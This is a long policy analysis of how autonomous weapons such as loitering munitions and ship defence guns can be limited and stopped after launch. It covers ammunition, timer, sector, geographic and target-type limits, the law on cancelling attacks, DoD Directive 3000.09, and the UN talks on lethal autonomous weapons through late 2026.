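Here r is the weapon's highest rate of attack, t is the time from the start of the failure until the stop takes effect, and N is the number of attacks the weapon can make with what it carries. Multiplying the result by the most harm one attack can do gives an upper bound on the total harm.

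According to the U.S. Navy's *MK 15* (2021), the Phalanx gun on its ships fires 4,500 rounds a minute, or 75 a second, at missiles and aircraft from a magazine of 1,550. If it starts firing at a friendly helicopter and the crew needs five seconds to stop it, it can fire 375 rounds. At that rate the magazine empties in about 21 seconds, which matches the figure in Defense Industry Daily's *Phalanx CIWS*, and a stop order after that makes no difference. Against boats and other slower threats, the gun fires 50 rounds a second, so it can fire 250 rounds in five seconds and empty its magazine in 31.

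A smaller magazine helps only if it runs out before the crew would have stopped the gun. If the crew takes five seconds, the gun fires 375 rounds, so halving the magazine to 775 makes no difference. If the gun instead needed a new command after every 100 rounds, it would stop after 1.3 seconds, sooner than most people could react.

With loitering munitions, the cap matters much more because each carries a single warhead. The munition in IAI's *Mini HARPY* (2025) has a 7-kilogram warhead and flies for an hour. Twenty of them can make at most 20 attacks with 140 kilograms of warheads. If they find one target a minute between them on average, a five-minute delay allows about five mistaken attacks. But an upper bound must use the highest attack rate, because all 20 could dive within five seconds if they detect the same decoy at once.

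The operator can lower the cap by launching fewer weapons at a time. Launching one every ten minutes leaves about six in the air when the operator learns of the first mistake. Waiting for the result of each attack before the next launch leaves none in the air, but 20 attacks could then take most of a day.

### One fault in many weapons

Weapons of the same type share software faults, so Scharre wants armed forces to add up the damage that all weapons of one type operating at the same time could do. He thinks thousands of people, however, are extremely unlikely to make the same mistake in the same way. His example of a shared fault comes from the F-22 fighter's first Pacific deployment, when eight aircraft crossed the International Date Line and their onboard computers shut down. Testing had not revealed the problem.

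The bound for a fleet is the bound for one weapon multiplied by the number of weapons that encounter the fault's trigger. If a date change made the Phalanx guns on 12 ships open fire together, they could fire 4,500 rounds in five seconds, and 18,600 in total if nobody stopped them.

The delay is also longer for a fleet, because somebody has to connect scattered reports and recognise a common cause. Suppose an army launches 60 one-hour munitions every hour, so that 60 are in the air at any time, and the enemy introduces a decoy that fools them all. Up to 70 munitions can attack wrong targets if the army stops launching after ten minutes, and up to 180 if it takes two hours.

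An automatic limit could shorten that delay. Scharre describes the "circuit breakers" of stock exchanges, which halt trading when prices fall too quickly. On one day in August 2015, more than 1,000 of them tripped. An army could similarly suspend launches after two attacks on targets that nobody can confirm. However, an enemy who learned the rule could stage two such attacks to halt further launches.

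Mechanical parts can share a fault as well. After the South African gun accident at Lohatlha, inspectors found sheared pins in ten of the army's 48 guns of that type, as Semono (2008) reported in *Lekota*. The same part had already failed in another country, but the manufacturer had not told South Africa. Worn parts usually break at different times, whereas a software fault can affect every weapon in the same second.

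### How far the argument goes

One reply to Scharre is that good organisations can run dangerous machines safely. As an example, he considers the US Navy's submarine safety programme, which checks design, materials, construction and testing. The Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat between 1915 and 1963, about one every three years. In the four decades after the programme began in 1963, it lost one, which had not been certified under the programme. Scharre doubts that many countries could hold all their autonomous weapons to such a standard. The task is also harder with autonomous weapons because an enemy may try to cause accidents, and nobody was trying to cause the ones that the submarine programme prevented.

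Scharre probably overstates the contrast between varied human errors and identical machine errors. The Patriot crews of 2003 had all learned to trust the same screen, so they shared a weakness. But their officers could change the rules within days and stop the mistake from spreading, which supports his main point about regaining control.

The argument also weakens as the limits tighten. A Harpy and a HARM can each destroy one wrong target, and a Harpy that could search only a small area for five minutes would be nearly as unlikely as a HARM to find one. But the HARM's crew still has a particular radar in mind and can consider who lives near it, whereas the Harpy's operator can judge only whether attacking radars somewhere in the area is acceptable.

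Scharre accepts that air defences need autonomy against mass missile attacks. He thinks the case is less clear for offensive weapons that nobody can supervise, and questionable at best for using such weapons against people. Attackers on foot move slowly enough that a human can approve each shot with little delay.

### Which limits depend on the least

A limit is more dependable when fewer things have to work for it to hold. The table starts with the most dependable.

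| Limit | What it depends on | Real example | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ammunition and fuel | Physical supply | Phalanx, 1,550 rounds | The crew loads more than the task needs |
| Timer | An onboard clock and whatever it triggers | Gator mine, 4 hours to 15 days | The battery or the charge fails |
| Firing sector | A mechanical stop or software | Naval guns, C-RAM | A part breaks, or the software tracks the wrong object |
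| Geographic bounds | Knowledge of position | Brimstone missile | False navigation signals or mistyped coordinates |
| Target type | Software that classifies objects | Harpy, radars only | Decoys and unfamiliar objects |

**Ammunition and fuel.** A hacked gun still cannot fire more rounds than it has. Fuel is a looser limit, partly because published flight times disagree. Scharre says the Harpy can fly for more than two and a half hours, while Palladyne AI's *HARPY Anti-Radiation Loitering Munition* advertises up to nine. The manufacturer's brochure, IAI's *HARPY* (2025), mentions "extended loitering capability" but gives no number. The figures may describe different versions, but planners relying on the fuel limit should assume nine hours until the manufacturer confirms a shorter time.

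**Timers.** An ordinary quartz clock with an error of 50 parts in a million drifts by less than half a second in two and a half hours. The weak point is the mechanism that acts when the time runs out. Crews set the American air-dropped Gator mine to destroy itself after 4 hours, 48 hours or 15 days, but scatterable mines in Kuwait failed to self-destruct far more often than expected. A timer that disconnects the firing circuit is simpler than one that has to set off a charge, but it leaves a live warhead to clear up.

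**Firing sectors.** Naval guns have limit stops, which keep the mount from turning too far, and firing cutouts, which break the firing circuit when the gun points at the ship. The cutouts use cams, metal discs cut to match the shape of the ship's structure. *System Alignment*, a US Navy gunnery manual, attributes cases of ships firing into their own superstructures to badly cut cams and poor maintenance.

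The Lohatlha gun also had a mechanical limit. According to Lekota (2007), in *M Lekota on accident during operation Seboka*, a computer keeps the barrel within set boundaries in electric mode, but the crew were using manual mode, in which they clamp it in place. The gun swung left anyway, and one barrel fired 15 to 20 shots "in under a second". At the usual rate for this type of gun, that would take about two seconds, still too little time for anyone to intervene.

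Software can move a sector as the situation changes. The Counter Rocket, Artillery, and Mortar system (C-RAM) draws a "Do Not Engage Sector" around each friendly aircraft and moves it with the aircraft. A human still approves every shot, so a tracking error alone does not bring down an aircraft.

**Geographic bounds.** Brimstone, an air-launched missile made by the European company MBDA, can search for vehicles by radar after launch. Slides from a Precision Strike Association (2006) meeting list settings for the target's position, the points where the search starts and stops, and self-destruction. According to Army Technology, a later starting point lets the missile pass safely over friendly troops. CSIS reports that an aircraft can carry 12 or more of the missiles, each with a 6.3-kilogram warhead. A full load could therefore make at least a dozen mistaken attacks. MBDA's *Brimstone datasheet*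 (2025) still offers a fire-and-forget mode against several targets at once.

A geographic limit depends on how accurately the weapon can determine its position. Suppose a munition may search a square five kilometres on each side, and the enemy broadcasts false satellite signals that shift its calculated position by two kilometres along one side. The area it searches will shift by the same distance, putting 40 percent of it outside the permitted square. An inertial unit needs no outside signal because it works out position from the weapon's own movements, but its error grows over time. A good one drifts by nearly two kilometres an hour, which is roughly 140 metres in a HARM's four-and-a-half-minute flight but could exceed 15 kilometres over nine hours.

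**Target type.** This limit depends on software that may misidentify what it finds, though some kinds of target are much easier to define than others. The Harpy, for example, looks for radar signals, which buses do not emit, but an enemy could put a cheap transmitter on the roof of a school. Although it ranks last, this limit is often indispensable because it is the only one in the table that distinguishes a bus from a tank when both are inside the permitted area.

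### A bus enters the permitted area

Suppose a munition is searching for tanks in the five-kilometre square, which a civilian road crosses. Three buses an hour use the road at 50 kilometres per hour, so each spends six minutes in the square. The expected number of buses present at some point during a search of T minutes is

3 / 60 × (T + 6)

A weapon that searches for four and a half minutes encounters about 0.5 buses on average, and one that searches for 150 minutes encounters 7.8. If the software has an independent 1 percent chance of mistaking each bus for a tank, the longer search raises the chance of a mistaken attack from about 0.5 percent to 7.5 percent. Operators can therefore reduce the danger considerably with the same software by setting a shorter timer or choosing a square without a road. But if the software mistakes every bus of a certain model for a tank, the first one to arrive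 may be enough to trigger a mistaken attack.

None of these limits helps if a bus pulls up beside a tank after the munition has correctly identified the tank. Someone has to see the bus and call off the attack, or the designers have to have given the munition a rule for checking the target's surroundings and a way to break off.

A late human decision prevented a mistake of this kind on 17 April 1999. Two American F-15Es were attacking a mobile radar in Serbia with a weapon that a crew member steered by video. In the account Scharre quotes, the picture became clearer 12 seconds before impact and showed what looked like a church steeple. With three seconds left, the crew member steered the weapon into an empty field several hundred metres away. Moving the impact by even 200 metres in three seconds takes more than four times the acceleration of gravity, so the time or the distance is probably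 approximate. The coordinates had come from the air operations centre, so a geographic limit drawn around them would have permitted the strike on the church.

### A target surrenders after launch

If a tank's crew climbs out with a white flag, software trained to recognise tanks will still recognise theirs. A short timer on the munition's search limits how long the crew remains in danger. A munition that can search for nine hours may arrive long after the crew has surrendered, perhaps when the soldiers taking them prisoner are standing around the tank.

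Designers can sometimes choose a target description that lets people make themselves safe. For example, a radar crew can switch off its transmitter, which leaves a radar-seeking munition with nothing to follow unless it has stored the location. An enemy crew can save its radar the same way, but an air defence battery is usually much less of a threat with its radar off, so the attacker still gains something.

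Most targets have no signal for surrendering to an autonomous weapon. A rule to spare anything that displays a white flag would require software that recognises flags reliably, and it would tempt enemy crews to fly one while they kept fighting. Limiting attacks to equipment protects soldiers who have walked away from it, but not those who surrender beside it.

### A ceasefire begins in mid-flight

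Timers work well if both sides know that a ceasefire will start at noon. The crew has to launch the last nine-hour munition by 03:00, or set any launched later to disarm at noon. Negotiators can also delay the ceasefire until the longest timer has run out.

A sudden ceasefire is harder to handle. Suppose an army launches ten munitions an hour, each able to fly for nine hours, so that 90 are in the air at any moment. If a ceasefire begins at noon, those the army cannot reach by radio may go on attacking until nine in the evening. If each munition had a one-hour timer, only ten would be in the air, and the last would disarm by one o'clock. One attack in that hour could still restart the war. The army would also have to launch nine times as many munitions to keep 90 searching.

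### Mistakes that limits leave in place

A limit cannot correct a mistake in the decision to launch. If a planner draws the permitted area around the wrong valley or types two digits of a coordinate in the wrong order, the weapon will stay within its bounds and attack the wrong people. Limits on ammunition and time then cap the number of attacks but do not prevent the first one.

Scharre raises a related problem with armed drones that return to base. Launching a Harpy means deciding to use force, because nobody can recover it, but commanders might send a reusable drone to patrol during a crisis without having decided to attack. The drone could then attack a genuine enemy radar, within every limit set on place, time and target type, and still start a war that nobody had chosen.

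### What tight limits cost

Armed forces often buy autonomous weapons to attack targets whose location they do not know. IAI promotes the Harpy as a weapon crews can launch "without prior intelligence on the target's location". The Harpy also flies for much longer than a HARM missile. Defenders can wait out a HARM by switching off their radar for five minutes, but switching it off for nine hours to wait out a Harpy leaves their airspace open.

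The American LOCAAS project, which never entered service, aimed to build a small munition that could find mobile missile launchers and other targets by itself. Under the design goals reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, each munition would search 50 square kilometres and cost 33,000 dollars in 1998 prices, and a fighter would carry 16 of them. One fighter could then search 800 square kilometres with munitions costing about half a million dollars. If each munition could search only five square kilometres, covering the same area would take 160 munitions, ten fighters and more than five million dollars. Better reconnaissance would reduce the difference, because a commander who knows roughly where the launcher is has a much smaller area to search.

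In air defence, limits set in advance can endanger the people the weapon protects. A Phalanx that must pause after every 100 rounds may be waiting for a new command when a missile is two seconds away. A 20-degree sector where the gun cannot fire takes up less than 6 percent of the horizon, but an enemy who knows about it can send a missile through it.

Enemies can learn the other limits too by watching where munitions turn back and when they disarm. They can then park their launchers just outside the permitted area or keep their radars off until the timers expire. Commanders can vary the limits between missions, which makes them harder to exploit but gives friendly troops more to remember.

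## What law and military doctrine require

The main legal duty to call off an attack comes from Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Under Article 57(2)(b), "an attack shall be cancelled or suspended" if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective or has special protection, as a hospital does. The same applies if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. If a school bus stops beside a tank, the tank remains a lawful target but attacking it may become unlawful, so an operator has to watch the surroundings as well as the target.

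Several military powers, including the United States, Israel and Turkey, have not joined the protocol. Customary law binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty, and the ICRC's 2005 study of it contains a similar rule. Under that rule, each side must do everything feasible to cancel or suspend the attack, and "feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, including the military ones. Some states dispute how much of this is settled custom. When Turkey joined the consensus at UN talks on autonomous weapons in September 2026, it stated that this did not mean it accepted the text's wording as settled customary law, according to a UN transcript.

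Neither version of the rule requires a weapon to have a radio or a stop button. A gunner cannot recall an artillery shell, and nobody considers artillery unlawful for that reason. But a shell spends little time in the air. Suppose an event that would make an attack unlawful, such as an ambulance arriving and staying, happens near a target once every ten hours on average. The chance of this happening during a shell's 40-second flight is about 0.1 percent. For a loitering munition that strikes nine hours after anyone last checked the target, the chance is 59 percent.

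### Who has to notice the mistake

Article 57(2)(b) does not specify to whom the mistake must become apparent. The paragraph before it applies to "those who plan or decide upon an attack", while the ICRC's 1987 commentary applies the duty to cancel mainly to those who carry the attack out. The commentary's reading works for a pilot or a gunner, but if an autonomous weapon is carrying out the attack and nobody is watching its video, the rule can be read in at least four ways.

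On the narrowest reading, the duty to cancel an attack arises only when a person notices a reason to cancel it. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by the UN's Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems, affirms that the law of armed conflict binds states and individuals, not machines. If a munition's camera films a school bus and nobody sees the picture, then on this reading nothing has become apparent, so nobody has breached the duty. This avoids blaming people for what they could not have known, but it also gives commanders a reason not to watch the camera feed.

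Under a second reading, the duty depends on what a reasonable operator would have noticed. Article 57 also requires "constant care" to spare civilians, so a commander who has a working video link and an available operator cannot avoid the duty by assigning no one to watch. When jamming cuts the link, monitoring is no longer feasible, and the second reading gives the same result as the first.

The third reading counts what the weapon's sensors detect. A state that lets a machine carry out an attack would have to build in the ability to cancel it, for example by making the munition break off when its software recognises a red cross. The legal question then depends largely on how confident the software must be before this counts as a detection, a threshold that an engineer chose months earlier. Suppose the software estimates a 30 percent chance that a vehicle is an ambulance. A person with that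 information would look again, but a munition programmed to break off only above 50 percent will attack. If the estimates are accurate, 30 of every 100 such vehicles it hits will be ambulances.

On the fourth reading, if nobody will be able to notice a change after launch, the person launching the weapon must have good reason to expect that no change will matter. The GGE on LAWS draft supports this approach by prohibiting the use of autonomous weapons if people cannot anticipate and limit their effects in an attack as the law requires. The ICRC called that prohibition essential in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). Without a link, a munition that searches for warships for 20 minutes in an empty stretch of sea could pass the test at launch, but it would probably fail if it spent nine hours over a port.

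The second and fourth readings work best together. Commanders would have to keep watch where they can and otherwise restrict launches to places and periods in which little is likely to change. A weapon that breaks off its attack when it detects a red cross is a useful extra precaution, but a commander who relied on that alone would be trusting the same software that may have chosen the wrong target.

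Lawyers also have to decide what counts as one attack. If 20 munitions launched together count as a single attack and the first hits a bus, the duty to suspend plainly covers the other 19. If each munition counts as a separate attack, the duty should usually still cover them, because the first mistake gives the commander reason to expect more mistakes from munitions running the same software.

### Mines and torpedoes that must become harmless

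An older treaty dealt with weapons beyond anyone's control by setting requirements for their design. During the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, both sides laid sea mines, many of which broke loose and went on killing Chinese sailors and fishermen after the war. The Hague Convention on submarine contact mines, adopted in 1907, responded with three rules:

- An unanchored mine must become harmless at most one hour after the person who laid it loses control of it.
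- An anchored mine must become harmless as soon as it breaks loose from its mooring.
- A torpedo must become harmless when it has missed its mark.

These rules apply when operators lose control of the mine, the cable breaks or the weapon misses the ship, whether or not anyone notices a mistake. The first rule resembles a permission signal with a very long timeout, and the second disarms a weapon that has left its permitted area.

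The convention covers only mines and torpedoes, and an hour would be far too long for an aircraft. A mine drifting at one metre per second travels 3.6 kilometres in an hour. To keep an uncontrolled loitering munition within a similar distance, a rule would have to limit its flight to about 86 seconds at 150 kilometres per hour, or 22 seconds at 600.

The torpedo rule protects the side that fires as well as everyone else. In October 1944, the American submarine USS Tang fired a torpedo that circled back and sank her, killing 78 of the 87 men on board. Homing torpedoes later made the rule harder to apply, because a torpedo that passes its target may turn round and search again, which makes it unclear whether it has "missed". The San Remo Manual, an expert restatement of the law of naval warfare published in 1994, requires torpedoes to sink or otherwise become harmless once they have completed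 their run, so a torpedo may keep searching until its fuel runs out. This version is easier to apply, but it gives the torpedo more time in which it may hit the wrong ship.

The 1907 rules left a large gap. An anchored mine that stays on its cable can sink a passenger ship years later and still comply with the design rule. The convention tried to fill the gap with other duties, such as warning shipping, as soon as military needs permit, about mined areas that are no longer watched. Designers of autonomous weapons face a similar problem because a munition can attack the wrong people while staying within its permitted area and time limit.

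### What the Pentagon requires of its own weapons

The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012 and rewritten in 2023, governs how the American military develops and fields autonomous weapons. Above all, it requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not require a person to approve each attack, or even to be able to stop one. A commander can exercise judgment by choosing when and where to launch.

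The closest thing to an automatic stop is the rule, mentioned earlier, on engagements that would exceed their intended time or area. Under this rule, a munition meant to search a valley for 20 minutes must disarm after 20 minutes unless someone extends the search. The rule would not prevent it from striking a clinic in the tenth minute. The time limit also depends on what the commander intended, so a nine-hour search complies if the commander wanted nine hours.

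The directive also requires an interface that trained operators can readily understand, that shows the weapon's status, and that provides clear procedures for activating and deactivating its functions. These requirements are sensible, but they set no time limit for deactivation. A procedure with three confirmation screens could be clear and still take six seconds, which is too slow for a munition in its final dive.

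After a software change, engineers must repeat tests to check that the change has not weakened critical safety features. Suppose an update improves image recognition but delays every stop order by two seconds. Engineers would miss the delay if they recorded only whether the munition eventually disarmed, and not how long it took.

Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons twice, before formal development and again before the military fields them. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews, joined by the under secretary for research in the first and the under secretary for acquisition in the second. Some weapons are exempt, including supervised defences against sudden or mass attacks on bases and vehicles. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the reviews in an urgent military need. Exemptions and waivers are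 therefore most likely when time is short, which is also when operators are least likely to stop a mistake.

The 2023 version of the directive added the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, adopted in 2020. One of them requires the ability to "disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". This comes closer than any other part of the directive to requiring a working stop order, but it doesn't specify how quickly the stop must take effect or whether it must work from a distance. Because the principle applies to AI, it may not cover an autonomous weapon that follows fixed rules, such as attacking any radar on a certain frequency.

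### American policy in 2026

The directive is an internal order, so the Pentagon can rewrite it without asking Congress. In June 2026, a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update it, which put the deadline in September at the latest. For stop orders, the most useful addition would be a plain rule for weapons that lose contact with their operators. The Pentagon could restore the 2012 rule for semi-autonomous weapons and extend it to autonomous ones. Autonomous weapons then could not start new attacks after losing the link, with listed exceptions for weapons such as torpedoes that never had one.

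An American targeting doctrine from April 2026 foresees supervised operation, in which AI acts while humans monitor it. If commanders adopt this approach for targeting decisions that people used to approve one by one, more attacks will depend on a stop order arriving in time.

Congress can make rules that the Pentagon cannot later drop on its own. Senators wrote provisions on autonomous weapons into their 2026 version of the annual defence bill. They bind the Pentagon only if they remain in the bill after negotiations with the House of Representatives and the president signs it.

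### Hold, tight and free

Military doctrine also governs when crews may fire. American and NATO air defence units work under one of three weapons control orders. A commander can change the order as the situation changes, or set different orders for different parts of the sky.

| Order | Aircraft that nobody has identified | Aircraft identified as hostile |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons free | Fire | Fire |
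| Weapons tight | Do not fire | Fire |
| Weapons hold | Fire only in self-defence or on a direct order | Fire only in self-defence or on a direct order |

Suppose 100 aircraft approach a battery, 90 of them friendly and ten enemy. Of the friendly aircraft, 85 send the correct identification signal and five have broken transponders. The crew can positively identify seven of the enemy aircraft as hostile. Under weapons free, the battery fires at everything it has not identified as friendly, which means all ten enemy aircraft and the five friendly ones with broken transponders. Under weapons tight, it fires only at the seven identified as hostile, which saves the five friendly aircraft but lets three enemy ones through.

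Under weapons tight, an autonomous weapon fires when its software labels an aircraft hostile, so the order fails if the label is wrong. Even weapons hold might not have saved the British Tornado in 2003, because the Patriot crew believed a missile was coming at them and could have fired in self-defence. The US Air Force later went further than weapons hold by barring Patriot batteries from firing without its approval, even in self-defence.

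"Weapons hold" is easy to confuse with "hold fire", the emergency order that applies to missiles already in flight as well as new launches. "Cease fire" stops only new launches, which makes sense when the missiles in flight are probably enough to destroy the target. If the target turns out to be an airliner, the duty to cancel the attack calls for a "hold fire" order.

Loitering munitions do not fit this vocabulary well, because each one is a missile in flight once it leaves its tube. If an army has 20 of them circling over a town and uses "cease fire" in the air defence sense, it will stop launching more, but the 20 will continue to choose and attack targets. Armed forces that use these weapons need an order that clearly covers those already in the air, and the software must carry out that order as the operator understands it.

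### The "and/or" in the UN draft

International talks on rules for autonomous weapons take place under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The 18 December 2025 draft from the Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (GGE on LAWS) asked states to ensure timely deactivation "and/or" a built-in mechanism for the weapon to destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself.

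Because of the "or", a weapon that nobody can recall can satisfy the clause. For example, a munition with no radio might search for nine hours and then destroy itself. If its operator learns after ten minutes that refugees have entered the search area, the operator cannot stop it during the remaining eight hours and 50 minutes, yet the munition complies because it has a self-destruct mechanism. A munition with a radio and no self-destruct mechanism also complies, although jamming could leave no way to make it harmless.

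Replacing "and/or" with "and" would solve both problems. An operator could stop the weapon while the link worked, and a built-in mechanism would take over if the link failed. But the change would exclude weapons that cannot receive orders, including those that run deep underwater, and armed forces would resist giving those up. A compromise would allow a weapon to have only a built-in mechanism, provided the mechanism acts within a short period. The 1907 rule set a one-hour limit of this kind for drifting mines. The period could depend on how far ahead people can reasonably predict what the weapon will encounter.

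The word "timely" also needs a definition. Deactivating a boat within a few minutes may be soon enough if it is patrolling an empty sea, but a munition three seconds from impact must receive the order almost at once. A clause could instead require the weapon to accept a stop order up to a stated point before impact, and testers could check whether it does.

The same draft would also have states limit the types of target, duration, area and number of attacks, and keep the weapon from significantly changing its own mission without human intervention, including through machine learning during use. Together with the ban on weapons with unpredictable effects, these measures could rule out using the nine-hour munition over a populated area. However, the draft introduced most of the measures with "should", so they restrict the munition only as far as states follow them.

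### The text of September 2026

The deactivation clause was still in the draft when the experts met for their last session, from 31 August to 4 September 2026. On 1 September, Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch urged states to keep paragraph 36, which included the ability to "deactivate or neutralize" the weapon (*Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, 2026). The ICRC had also asked states to keep the paragraph's practical measures and warned against making them less detailed.

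Two days later the chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, circulated a revision that dropped an entire paragraph. According to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), he removed it because some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" risked weakening existing obligations. Austria regretted the deletion and said the paragraph had covered manufacturing, among other matters. So at least one of the paragraphs whose loss Austria later criticised was not about stopping a weapon.

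The chair also explained how the group understood its definition of an autonomous weapon, according to the United Nations transcript of 4 September. If officers send a munition against a particular formation that they have identified themselves, the formation counts as a "specific group of targets". If they give the munition a category, such as tanks, and it selects which tanks to attack, it falls within the definition. This distinction implies that the rules on autonomous weapons, including any rule on deactivation, might not cover a munition sent against one known column, even if it selects the individual vehicles itself.

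On the last day the delegates continued past their deadline and adopted the report overnight. Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* describes the text as non-binding and says the United States had sought flexibility in areas including human judgement. The director of Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of campaign groups, told Reuters that states had substantially diluted the text "in the last hours".

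Public accounts of the final version do not settle whether the deactivation clause survived:

- Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) lists several cuts, including the references to predictability, reliability and ethical considerations. Deactivation is not on the list.
- Panama regretted the loss of measures on how to apply human judgement and control in practice, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The deactivation clause was a measure of that kind.
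- Italy said at the same meeting that the text still contained measures that put human judgement and control into practice, and that people could exercise control "directly or indirectly".
- France said that limits on a weapon changing its own mission parameters were missing. Hours before the adoption, Turkey had still been commenting on a paragraph that dealt with them.

The French and Turkish statements suggest that a neighbouring safeguard was removed on the final evening, and the deactivation clause may have been removed too. Watson's *Uno erzielt Fortschritt bei Einschränkung von «Killer-Robotern»* (2026) reported that the adopted document had not been published. UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, has since listed the final report as CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, and only its wording can show whether the clause remains. Even if it does, no state has a legal duty to follow it, and a timer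 alone would satisfy it unless the "or" has been removed.

### What governments and campaigners want

By September, 76 states supported negotiating binding rules, according to Human Rights Watch. Seventy of them were members of the convention, about 55 percent of its 128 members. But the members decide by consensus, so one objection can block a decision.

The United States and Russia prefer national guidelines to a binding treaty. According to the United Nations transcript of a preparatory meeting in September, the American delegation praised the agreed text but wanted more time to work out how existing law applies and when states should review modified weapons. A software update, for example, can change how a weapon responds to a stop order. Russia saw no convincing argument for new restrictions and thought autonomous weapons could reduce the harm of war. It accepted that human control is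 important but wanted each state to decide what form it takes. Under that approach, one army could require a working radio link while another required only a timer.

Turkey opposed using the group's work as a step towards a binding treaty. It also said that references to human control should not require "constant direct human control" in every phase of a weapon's use. This position is compatible with a duty to deactivate, because an operator can have the power to stop a weapon without steering it. But if losing contact for a few seconds counted as losing control, the position would conflict with a rule that the weapon must disarm whenever contact is lost.

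Austria argued that another round of discussion would solve nothing and called for negotiations on a protocol. It warned that many different national approaches could undermine the law. Such differences also matter in practice to allied troops, who may have to work near each other's weapons and need to know what those weapons will do when ordered to stop.

The ICRC wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, partly because wounded or surrendering soldiers are difficult to recognise. It would limit other autonomous weapons to targeting objects that are "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, missiles and warships. These seldom change status, whereas a civilian bus can become a lawful target while it carries soldiers and stop being one when they get off. The proposal would therefore reduce how often someone has to call off an attack because the target's status has changed.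 It would help less when a civilian bus parks beside a tank. In November the ICRC also asked for an effective means of deactivating the autonomous weapons that remain lawful, according to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan.

Stop Killer Robots likewise wants to ban weapons that target people and those that humans cannot meaningfully control. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), the coalition joined Human Rights Watch and Amnesty International in calling for treaty negotiations limited to one year.

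### Two more years of talks

The review conference that was to decide the next step met in Geneva from 16 November and ended early on 21 November 2026. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed starting negotiations. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding rules, and the United States had asked for five more years of work, according to heise online's *Verhandlungen über Killer-Roboter*.

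The compromise gives the expert group two years to produce an instrument. The conference chose the word "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The group will also recommend whether the instrument should be binding, the Turkish news channel Anews reported. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the agreement a "significant achievement" and stressed that a binding treaty was still possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity, and Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down".

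Both assessments are reasonable. The major military powers have agreed for the first time to help write a text, but any of them can still block a strict rule on deactivation or insist that it remain voluntary. Al Bayan, citing Reuters, reports that some observers want to move the negotiations outside the convention if the consensus rule continues to block a treaty. Governments did this with anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Both treaties have much stricter rules than the convention, but the United States and Russia joined neither. An autonomous weapons treaty negotiated this way could require every weapon to accept a stop order and disarm when contact is lost, but some of the countries most likely to build weapons that do neither might not join.
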